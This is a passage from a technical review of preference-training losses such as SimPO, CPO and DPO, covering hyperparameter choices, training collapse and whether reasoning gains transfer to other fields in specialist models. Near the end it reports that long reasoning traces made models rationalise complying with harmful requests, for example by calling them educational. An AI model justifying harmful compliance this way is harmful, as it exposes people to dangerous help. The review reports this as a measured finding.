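| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
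| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs from a better reward model | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 10⁻⁶ |

The chosen ratio varies almost sevenfold, but a wrong ratio may have little effect on the score. Setting γ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 4.7 points for Mistral-Base, but by only 1.2 points for Mistral-Instruct (from 32.1% to 30.9%), which is less than the standard deviation of the score. Meng and colleagues advise a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, although three of the five values in the table fall outside that range.

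ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, a guide to a training library, repeats the same ranges and lists defaults of β = 2 and γ = 1. Its worked example trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply in Chinese. A medical or chemistry team that keeps the defaults is using values that come from work on general chat.

The case for β = 10 is weaker than it appears from the scores. Llama-3-Instruct's win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7% with the settings in the last row, but the researchers had also switched to a better reward model for labelling the pairs. DPO, whose loss has no γ, gained nearly eight points from the new pairs, so most of SimPO's nine-point gain probably came from them too.

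Meng and colleagues tuned CPO less in the same study. They tried three values of its β, kept the likelihood weight at 1, and reported only the best result. When the likelihood term is summed, a weight of 1 makes CPO mostly SFT, so its weak chat scores may be due to that weight as much as to the method.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a wider search in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which tested whether a model can learn from pairs in which even the chosen answer comes from a weaker model. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a general model, on chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. For SimPO, they tried all 32 combinations of two dataset sizes, four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, and four pairs of β and γ. The ratio γ/β was always 0.3 or 0.5, so the search covered β much more thoroughly than the margin.

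| Training | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| SimPO | 62.4 | 81.8 | 40.6 | 28.4 |
| DPO | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |

SimPO raised both mathematics scores substantially, so it does not always harm reasoning. It still scored a point lower than DPO overall, and 70% of that gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark for which SimPO first became known. Geng and colleagues published results for only one of the combinations of SimPO settings they tried, so their search shows how well a tuned SimPO can perform, but not whether an untuned one would lose half a point or ten.

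The choice of pairs can matter more than any of these settings. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used SimPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled in several ways. One method scored each answer by how much more probable it was under a strong model than under a weak one. When the two models were too similar, the labels were poor and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose only from 22.9% to 23.3%. With labels from a strong trained reward model, it reached 55.2%. These two results are 32 points apart, compared with a range of 15 points across the three learning rates that Meng and colleagues tried. A verifier makes labelling errors much rarer on questions with an answer key, but developers still have to decide which right answer to pair with which wrong one.

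### Seventy-six runs on mathematics

Dokmeci and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on reasoning. They generated five solutions per problem in four ways and kept problems with two or three correct solutions. A reward model then picked the best correct and the best incorrect solution for each pair. This gave four sets of between 1,097 and 1,586 pairs. On each set they tried six settings for SimPO, eight for DPO, three for ORPO and two for SFT, with five passes through the data each time. The table shows the lowest and highest GSM8K scores across settings. The original model scored 76.1%.

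| How the model generated solutions | SimPO, six settings | DPO, eight settings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 77.7–80.7% | 75.8–77.6% |
| A prompt that asks for reasoning and reflection | 75.7–77.6% | 76.0–77.6% |
| Tree search | 77.6–78.0% | 76.1–77.8% |
| Five different approaches, one solution from each | 82.5–83.2% | 77.3–81.2% |

On these figures, SimPO is no more sensitive than DPO. The data again mattered more, since even the worst SimPO setting with five approaches beat the best one with any other data. But that advantage disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples. The original model then scored 83.9%, SimPO with plain sampling 85.9%, and SimPO with five approaches 85.0%. Training may therefore have partly taught the model to do without examples what it could already do with a few, which fits the skeptical view of the last stage.

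Dokmeci and colleagues conclude that β = 10 consistently beats β = 2.5 for SimPO, but their table supports this only weakly. In the eight comparisons where both settings use the same data and learning rate, β = 10 with γ = 0.3 averages 79.3% on GSM8K and β = 2.5 with γ = 0.55 averages 78.9%. On MATH, β = 2.5 scores higher, averaging 49.7% against 48.8%. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

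The margins were also very small. At β = 10 and γ = 0.3, γ/β is 0.03, so the chosen answer's tokens need to be only 3% more probable on average than the rejected answer's. This setting produced the best GSM8K score in the study, 83.2%. Citrus used a margin 18 times as large and also improved. But the grid tested no ratio above 0.22, so it cannot show how a large margin affects mathematics scores.

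A more serious limitation is that every score in the grid comes from the best of the five passes, which the researchers chose by its score on the test questions. The grid leaves out the scores from the other passes. The next table shows MATH accuracy across the passes for the pairs from tree search, using the best setting for each loss.

| Training | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
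| SFT | 47.8% | 48.8% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 46.6% |
| ORPO | 49.4% | 49.8% | 48.0% | 47.2% | 50.8% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 49.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| SimPO | 50.6% | 42.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

SimPO scored a respectable 50.6% in the grid, but after two more passes over the training pairs the model could solve hardly any problems. With 1,586 pairs and batches of 16, this collapse took fewer than 300 updates. DPO lost about ten points on the same pairs, so its reference model limited the decline but did not prevent it.

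SimPO did not always collapse. With five approaches, it averaged 81.5% on GSM8K over its five passes, close to its best pass. With the reflection prompt, it averaged 53.0%, although its best pass reached 77.6%. Dokmeci and colleagues found that many of the rejected answers from the reflection prompt were repetitive and very poor. A model can learn to avoid such answers without learning any mathematics. The researchers suspect that the tree-search pairs gave conflicting signals, but they did not test this.

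Within the grid, the number of passes therefore had a larger measured effect on reasoning than β, γ or the learning rate. Developers who save the model after every pass and test each version on held-out questions can stop training when reasoning starts to decline, instead of running a fixed three passes and possibly not noticing a collapse until the end.

### Better rankings, worse text

A model can collapse in this way while its loss keeps improving, and *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The researchers found that preference training adds nearly the same shift to this state at every position, for chosen and rejected answers alike. In four models that collapsed, the shift lowered the log-probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed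 the gap between them by no more than 2.7 on average. A loss that depends only on the gap therefore does very little to prevent the shift.

The shift also makes certain tokens more probable in every context. Once one of them becomes more probable than the tokens the model would normally choose, the model starts to repeat it. One Llama-2 model, trained to rank four answers about driving situations, put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen cases, but nearly all the text it generated was the fragment "textt" repeated.

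To compare losses, Li and colleagues define a loss's demand as the gap per token at which its push has fallen to about 1% of its value at a zero score margin. For SimPO, the demand is roughly (5 + γ)/β, which gives 3.0 at β = 2 and γ = 1 but 1.04 at Citrus's settings. Demand can therefore differ about threefold between two settings with almost the same γ/β.

They then trained models on a general chat dataset. The table shows the share of samples that were repetitive or nearly empty, and how often a reward model scored a sample higher than one from the starting model. Normal training length is about three-quarters of a pass through SimPO's original training data.

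| Loss and starting model | Demand | Length of training | Degenerate samples | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO without a margin, β = 0.12, Llama-2 | 42 | Normal | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 42 | Normal | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 | 2.4 | Normal | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama-2 | 2.4 | Three times | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | Normal | 1.3% | 63% |
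| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | Three times | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2 | 0.3 | Normal | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2 | 0.3 | Three times | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the loss that required the largest gap per token did not prevent the collapse, which counts against the idea that SimPO is fragile because it lacks one. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO is stable because it sums over the whole answer. The margin it needs is spread over hundreds of tokens, so the loss stops widening the gap at about 0.3 per token. On this evidence, SimPO with a larger β should be safer, though they ran it only at β = 2 and 2.5.

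The two rows that start after SFT are the most relevant to specialist developers, whose own models start there. The shorter run improved the model, but the longer run left it worse than it was after SFT, without producing any of the repetition that a simple automatic check would catch.

Demand does not explain every failure. SimPO from the SFT model had a higher demand than SimPO from Llama-2, but did not collapse onto a single token. In the mathematics grid, the SimPO run on reflection pairs that averaged 53.0% used β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a demand of only 0.55. Its poor rejected answers or its learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ could have caused the failure. Li and colleagues worked with chat and driving data and ran most settings only once, so it is unknown whether the same shift caused the collapses on mathematics.

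Many developers tuning these losses choose among runs by how often the model ranks held-out pairs correctly, which can be a misleading guide to answer quality. Across 17 Llama-2 runs, the models that ranked pairs best tended to write the worst answers, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and the reward model's preference. Accuracy on newly generated answers takes longer to measure, but it would have revealed the collapse in answer quality.

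### Does a likelihood term make training safer?

Citrus's developers published no run without the likelihood term, but other experiments partly support their view that it makes training more stable.

In the mathematics grid, SFT and ORPO, which both include the SFT loss, stayed stable over five passes on the tree-search pairs, while DPO and SimPO did not. This is encouraging for CPO-SimPO, which adds the SFT loss to SimPO, although ORPO differs from SimPO in more than its likelihood term, and the ORPO and SimPO runs used different learning rates.

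Li and colleagues tested the likelihood term more directly, on the driving data with a weight of 1. After three times the normal training, 71% of the probability lost by the model's usual tokens still went to a single rare token, but only 2% of the generated samples were degenerate. The term kept the text readable without removing the underlying shift. To remove the shift, the researchers excluded it when computing the loss and added a penalty on its size or on its effect on the vocabulary. No single token then received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and the models ranked held-out pairs almost as well as before. The researchers have not tried this on reasoning traces.

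Lowering the learning rate may be a better first remedy than adding an SFT loss. In the Llama-3 experiments by Meng and colleagues, adding an SFT loss to SimPO recovered about 64% of the lost GSM8K accuracy, with a chat win rate of 41.4%. Halving the learning rate recovered about 93% of the lost accuracy on a slightly different version of the test, with a chat win rate of 44.6%, and required no extra setting. A developer can do both, but a model trained with a likelihood term can still lose much of its accuracy if the learning rate is too high, as happened in the ORPO runs.

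The choice of α is still largely guesswork. Dokmeci and colleagues kept ORPO's weight at 1 throughout, and Meng and colleagues reported a single result for SimPO with an SFT loss. The Citrus team chose 0.05 for one pair of models.

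## Do the gains carry over to other domains?

The learning rate that gave SimPO its best chat score on Llama-3 also lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics by about 20 points. Meng and colleagues investigated the drop only after users had complained. The developers of a specialist model could easily miss a similar drop, because most of their tests come from the field they trained it for.

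### Three tests of transfer

Suppose developers have trained a medical model on exam questions like the one about gout. They can test it on hospital cases, a new benchmark in the same field. They can also test it on contract law or organic chemistry, to see whether practice in medical reasoning helps in a different field. Finally, they can test retention by checking whether the model still does arithmetic, follows formatting instructions and refuses dangerous requests as well as it did before this training.

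The same benchmark can measure either retention or a gain in a new field, depending on the model's starting score. If a model already scores 92% on GSM8K, its score can fall much further than it can rise, so the benchmark measures retention. Gains are harder to interpret for a pretrained model that has never learned to answer questions. It scores badly on nearly every benchmark, partly because it doesn't give its answers in the expected form, so almost any training that teaches it to answer will look like transfer.

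Published scores for specialist models mostly cover new benchmarks in the same field. Wang and colleagues tested Citrus on medical exams, hospital cases and the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro, but did not measure how its 5,000 non-medical pairs affected performance in other subjects. Kawakami and colleagues found that their last stage added 0.6 points on four other medical tests. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies of online reinforcement learning also tested models in the fields they were trained on. Accuracy scores can also miss a loss. The preference stage made Resonance easier to talk out of a correct answer even as its accuracy rose.

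### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

The best-known pessimistic result concerns SFT. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. For SFT, they sampled answers from the larger Qwen3-32B and kept the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows results on competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), health exams (HeadQA), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting false statements (HaluEval).

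| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | HeadQA | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 60.4% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 37.6% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's traces | 85.0% | 55.9% | 21.9% | 34.8% | 42.3% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 87.8% | 57.7% | 40.6% | 40.2% | 70.0% | 40.7% |

Both methods raised the mathematics and science scores, but SFT lowered the other four, while GRPO raised those too. The GRPO model also stayed much closer to the base model. On the instruction-following prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its next-token probabilities and the base model's was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for a second SFT model, trained on the teacher's answers without long reasoning. In a reply to a request for a resignation email, GRPO changed the ranking of 14 tokens. SFT on long traces changed 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively"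 that are typical of mathematics traces.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models, using a transferability index. The index divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Models trained with reinforcement learning generally scored higher, but the index can be misleading when the starting score or the mathematics gain is small, so the individual scores are more reliable. In the controlled experiment, the SFT model without long reasoning got an index of 742 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 80 for GRPO. Almost all of the 742 came from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7%.

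This experiment compares SFT on a teacher's answers with GRPO on the model's own answers, so both the training method and the source of the answers differ. That makes it weaker evidence about RFT.

Reinforcement learning looks less reliable in the study by Hu and colleagues. They compared 18 published models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. A few models with extreme results affect these averages, but 12 of the 18 did worse outside their training fields, and the median change there was a loss of 2.5 points.

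Two of the 18 were finance specialists. Fino1-8B lost 3.8 points on finance and 27.9 elsewhere, and its 14-billion-parameter successor lost 3.6 and 5.4. These losses are measured against the general models the two started from, so they reflect all of the specialist training. Fino1-8B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with three options each, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so neither Fino1-8B nor its starting model can have been answering in the expected form, and the drop is little evidence of lost medical knowledge. The fall from 64.2% to 48.4% on TabFact, a test of judging whether a table supports a statement, is more worrying.

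In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model separately on 40,000 problems from each of the three areas. The version trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. It improved at programming but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions, and the gap between the trained area and the others widened during training before levelling off. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved mathematics but lowered accuracy on the medical, legal and financial tests as a group. These subjects may share too little reasoning for practice on one set of questions to help with another.

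The two studies' results probably differ because their models started from different points. Qwen3-14B-Base had not had instruction training, so reinforcement learning on mathematics could also teach it to answer other questions properly. The smaller distilled model could already do this, as a specialist model can before its last training stage. But the starting point can't explain the whole difference, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could also answer questions already, and GRPO on mathematics still raised its accuracy in the other fields by 1.4 points.

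### The dip and the recovery

SFT may also transfer better than Huan and colleagues found. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 verified mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, their results roughly matched those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics, limited gains in programming and science, and losses in following instructions. When they continued to eight passes, scores in several other fields first fell, then recovered and finally exceeded those of the base model.

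Answer length helps explain this pattern. Early in training, the model wrote much longer answers and kept exploring unproductive paths. The researchers think it had picked up the form of long reasoning before learning what makes it work. As scores recovered, answers became shorter, and correct ones contained more checking of earlier steps.

The table compares training schedules and data for the 14-billion-parameter model. Every run made 640 updates.

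| Training data and schedule | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 long traces, eight passes | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| 2,500 long traces, eight passes | 94.9% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 long traces, one pass in small batches | 92.9% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning, eight passes | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
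| Human solutions of mixed quality, eight passes | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long traces for an arithmetic game, eight passes | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Eight passes over 2,500 traces beat one pass over 20,000 by 13 points on GPQA, with the same batch size and number of updates. The one-pass run trailed by only two points on MATH500 but by almost 14 on the harder AIME problems, so MATH500 alone would not have shown how much transfer was missing. Poor data did more harm than a short schedule. The human solutions, which often skipped steps, lowered all four scores, including those for mathematics.

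The arithmetic game, in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target, involves no science. Training on its traces still raised the GPQA score by nine points, so some of what transfers must be a method of solving problems, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. How far it transfers seems to depend on what the model already knows. The same traces barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, although they raised its MMLU-Pro score from 34.3% to 47.5%. When trained on the mathematics traces, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved only marginally or got worse on every benchmark, even late in training.

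Retention was worse than these reasoning scores suggest, because the long traces made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In one analysis, 67% of the trained model's responses contained reasoning that justified answering such a request, for example by calling it educational. The figure was 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 6% for the base model. Developers of specialist models would miss this change if they tested only reasoning.

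Ren, Wang and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same questions and the same number of updates but different amounts of compute. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. This result and those of Hu and colleagues make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning transfers and SFT does not.

The same dip may be shallow or absent when a specialist's last stage is RFT, because RFT trains the model on traces in its own style and so gives it no new form to imitate. The advice to train for longer is also risky for SimPO. In the runs on tree-search pairs, SimPO's mathematics score fell after the second pass and collapsed after the third. The first fall could have been mistaken for a dip, so a developer needs several checkpoints to tell a temporary loss from the start of a collapse.

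### Imitating wrong answers

One experiment found that training models to imitate wrong answers improves transfer, whereas CPO and SimPO use wrong answers as examples to avoid. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then used plain SFT to train other models on either the correct traces or an equal number of wrong ones, so no model learned from its own outputs. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests and on three general reasoning tests that the training did not cover.

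| Student model | Mathematics, correct traces | Mathematics, wrong traces | General, correct traces | General, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

Models trained on wrong traces scored about 12 points higher on general reasoning and lost little in mathematics. The researchers argue that a wrong trace often contains many sound steps, and that varied errors keep a model from settling on a few solution templates. Training on correct and wrong traces together worked about as well as training on wrong traces alone.

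There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. First, the researchers had a language model classify the errors in 3,660 wrong mathematics traces, and it put 2,599 of them (71%) in a category named "Evaluation System" and found calculation errors in only 27. The category's name suggests a problem with how answers were checked. If so, many of the "wrong" traces may have contained sound mathematics. Second, the effect was much smaller in the other direction. When the traces came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, wrong ones led to mathematics scores only 2.0 points higher on average, and the two largest models did not benefit.

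Even if the effect is real, it is stronger evidence against filtering than for preference training. If wrong traces help transfer because of their sound steps, CPO and SimPO could remove some of that benefit by making those steps less likely along with the errors.

### ORPO on seven unusual subjects

In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) used ORPO, a loss more like CPO, to train Qwen3-8B on 5,079 pairs of answers from seven subjects that rarely appear in benchmarks: old computer systems, office politics, home engineering, supply chains, regulation, cyberattacks and crises at events. A much larger Qwen model wrote both answers in each pair. The chosen answers used tags to separate fact-checking, calculation and wider exploration, while the rejected ones sounded competent but contained a serious flaw. To prevent leakage, Ubukata removed training examples that closely resembled questions in the two test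 sets.

With the ordinary prompt, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 43.0% to 52.8% on GPQA. A different prompt and a variable temperature brought the GPQA score to 52.9%, which gives the paper's headline gain of 9.9 points. However, the original model failed to give a usable answer to 31% of the GPQA questions, compared with 4% after training. If every missing answer gets the 25% credit expected from guessing, the headline gain shrinks to 3.7 points and the gain with the ordinary prompt to 3.1. With only 198 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

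Much of the improvement therefore came from finishing answers within the token limit. The average GPQA answer shrank from 5,875 tokens to 2,772. The original model was right on 62% of the questions it answered and the trained model on 55% of those it answered, though the original probably left the harder questions unanswered. MMLU-Pro had a tighter limit of 2,048 tokens, and the original model's answers averaged 1,742, so unfinished answers may explain much of the gain there too.

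Shorter reasoning is still a useful ability to transfer between fields. But Ubukata reports no scores for SFT on the chosen answers or for DPO, saying only that SFT reduced general performance in preliminary tests, so it is unclear whether the improvement needed the rejected answers. The teacher also generated all the pairs, whereas a specialist model's last training stage usually relies on the model's own answers.

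### Why a model's own answers should disturb it less

There is a good theoretical reason to expect less forgetting from on-policy data. Let P* be the target of RFT, the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed, and let Q be any other distribution that contains only correct answers, such as a teacher's. If p(x) is the model's success rate on the question, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}) = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P^*) - \log p(x)$$

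The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P*. RFT's target is therefore the distribution closest to the original model among those with no wrong answers. For the gout question, which has a 37.5% success rate, that distance is 0.98 for a whole trace. If a teacher's wording diverged from the model's by 0.3 per token, the distance over a 200-token trace would be 60.

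Individual tokens show the same effect. SFT raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. This factor is 0.3 for a token from the model's own trace with a probability of 70%, and 0.99 for a teacher's token to which the model assigns a probability of 1%. The larger updates change the model's style as well as its conclusions, and the new style can appear in unrelated tasks, as the stray "Wait" did in the resignation email.

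The argument has two gaps. It relies on distance measured on the training questions, while forgetting happens on other questions that depend on the same parameters. It also covers only RFT, not CPO or SimPO. In a preference pair, the model also generated the rejected trace, and the loss makes that trace less likely without specifying which outputs should become more likely instead.

*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) uses the formula to design training data. The paper notes that ordinary rejection sampling draws directly from P* when a model can already answer a question. For questions the model cannot answer, the method starts from an expert's solution. It repeatedly cuts the trace at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest in its own words, with access to the expert's solution. Rewrites to which the original model assigns higher probability are more likely to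 be kept. The resulting data are close to on-policy, although the information in them comes from an expert. By the paper's formula for token use, the chosen settings use about 270,000 tokens per training question, equivalent to 145 full-length traces.

In chemistry, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.3% to 66.0% on the new task, while the average across five existing abilities fell from 60.3% to 58.6%. SFT on the expert traces reached 61.8% on the new task but lowered that average to 52.0%. In mathematics, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on harder problems from 31.5% to 49.5%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. The average on three tests outside mathematics barely changed.

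Medicine was less encouraging. The last column averages MMLU, GSM8K and three other tests in science and mathematics.

| Training on medical questions | Medicine | MMLU | GSM8K | Five older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 35.3% | 68.7% | 91.8% | 60.3% |
| SFT on expert answers | 44.8% | 61.4% | 36.4% | 35.3% |
| SFT on one rewrite in the model's own words | 45.7% | 57.1% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
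| On-policy self-distillation | 46.6% | 55.3% | 74.2% | 50.1% |
| SFT on repeatedly sampled rewrites | 45.8% | 52.3% | 83.3% | 51.6% |

Rewriting the SFT data helped preserve mathematical ability, as the theory predicts, and a single rewrite gave nearly all the benefit. But MMLU scores got worse, and were lowest after SFT on the most on-policy data. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own samples guided by a copy of itself that can see the expert's answer, also lost more on MMLU than ordinary SFT did. Karan and colleagues tuned the number of passes and the learning rate separately for each method, so longer or stronger training might explain part of the pattern. Even so, in the field where a specialist developer would most want it to work, the best method for retention lost almost nine points on average across the older abilities.

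### Less forgetting without the model's own answers

In *MetaGDPO*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues found little forgetting when all the training data came from a stronger model. They collected about 5,000 questions on mathematics, general reasoning and safety, including some on skills the student model already had, and took ten answers to each from DeepSeek-R1. Their loss is a variant of DPO that keeps the reference model and compares neighbouring answers in a ranking of the ten.

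Trained this way, Qwen3-8B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 79.2% to 80.1%, and its GPQA score from 59.1% to 62.1%. SFT on LIMO, a set of 817 hard mathematics problems, instead cut the mathematics average to 70.6% and GPQA to 34.3%. (The original Qwen3-8B's 59.1% on GPQA is also higher than the best score in Ubukata's experiment, which suggests that the token limit was holding the model back there.)

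Some of these gains don't show retention, because the training mix included questions from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which were also among the tests. The run on LIMO alone is a cleaner check, and there mathematics scores fell slightly with the ranking loss, but less than they had under SFT on the same problems. The loss may therefore matter as much as the source of the answers. Both answers in a comparison come from the same teacher, so much of the teacher's style should cancel out, while SFT trains the student to copy all of it. Zhang and colleagues did not try their loss without the reference model, so they did not test whether the reference model prevents forgetting.

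Preference training with a reference model, as in DPO, does not guarantee that a language model keeps its other abilities either. When Tian, Zhao and colleagues used DPO to train DeepDistill-32B on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, the model's instruction-following score fell by 13 points.

SimPO's results on tests outside chat also fit poorly with a simple rule that on-policy data preserves a model's other abilities. The preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained its own answers, yet SimPO and DPO both badly damaged its grade-school mathematics, while CPO did little damage. But SimPO improved the mathematics of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Geng and colleagues trained at lower learning rates on other models' answers. Halving the learning rate also prevented most of the damage in the later Llama-3 experiments. For SimPO, the size of the updates seems to matter more for retaining abilities than who wrote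 the answers.

Meng and colleagues expected little forgetting without a reference model, citing a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects and tasks, and the general robustness of language models. Their trained models did stay close to the starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Broad data is the hardest of these conditions for specialist models to meet, because their preference pairs come mostly from one field and often in one format. Adding general pairs, as Citrus's developers did, is a sensible precaution, but a developer has to test the model on other subjects to know whether it works.

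### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly measures what CPO or SimPO does to a specialist model's abilities outside its field. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of training. Huan et al., Hu et al., Ren et al., Tian et al. and Karan et al. studied SFT, online reinforcement learning or self-distillation, Ubukata used ORPO, and Zhang et al. kept a reference model. Meng et al. and Geng et al. used SimPO, but on general models. The two specialist examples are Citrus, whose developers published no scores outside medicine and biology, and the CPO models of Singh, Su and Howard, which they tested only on questions about tables.

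A useful experiment would take one medical model that has finished SFT on reasoning traces and train separate copies with RFT, with each preference loss, and with SFT on only the chosen answers. Each preference loss would need at least two learning rates, and one set of runs should replace a tenth of the medical pairs with general ones. After every pass, the developers would test each copy on hospital cases, on other fields such as law and chemistry, and on existing abilities such as arithmetic, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The baseline has to be the model just before the last stage, because a comparison with the original general model would also measure the effects of all the earlier training.

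The tests also need enough questions to keep chance differences small. With one answer per question, two independent runs can differ by almost ten points on GPQA's 198 questions by chance, but by only a little over one point on MMLU-Pro's 12,000. Developers should also report how many answers were unfinished or unreadable, since such answers accounted for much of the apparent change in *D-CoT* and probably in Fino1's scores.

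A smaller version would need no new training. Wang and colleagues already scored Citrus on MedQA before and after CPO-SimPO. If they still have the earlier checkpoint, they could test both checkpoints on GSM8K, IFEval and a law exam within days.
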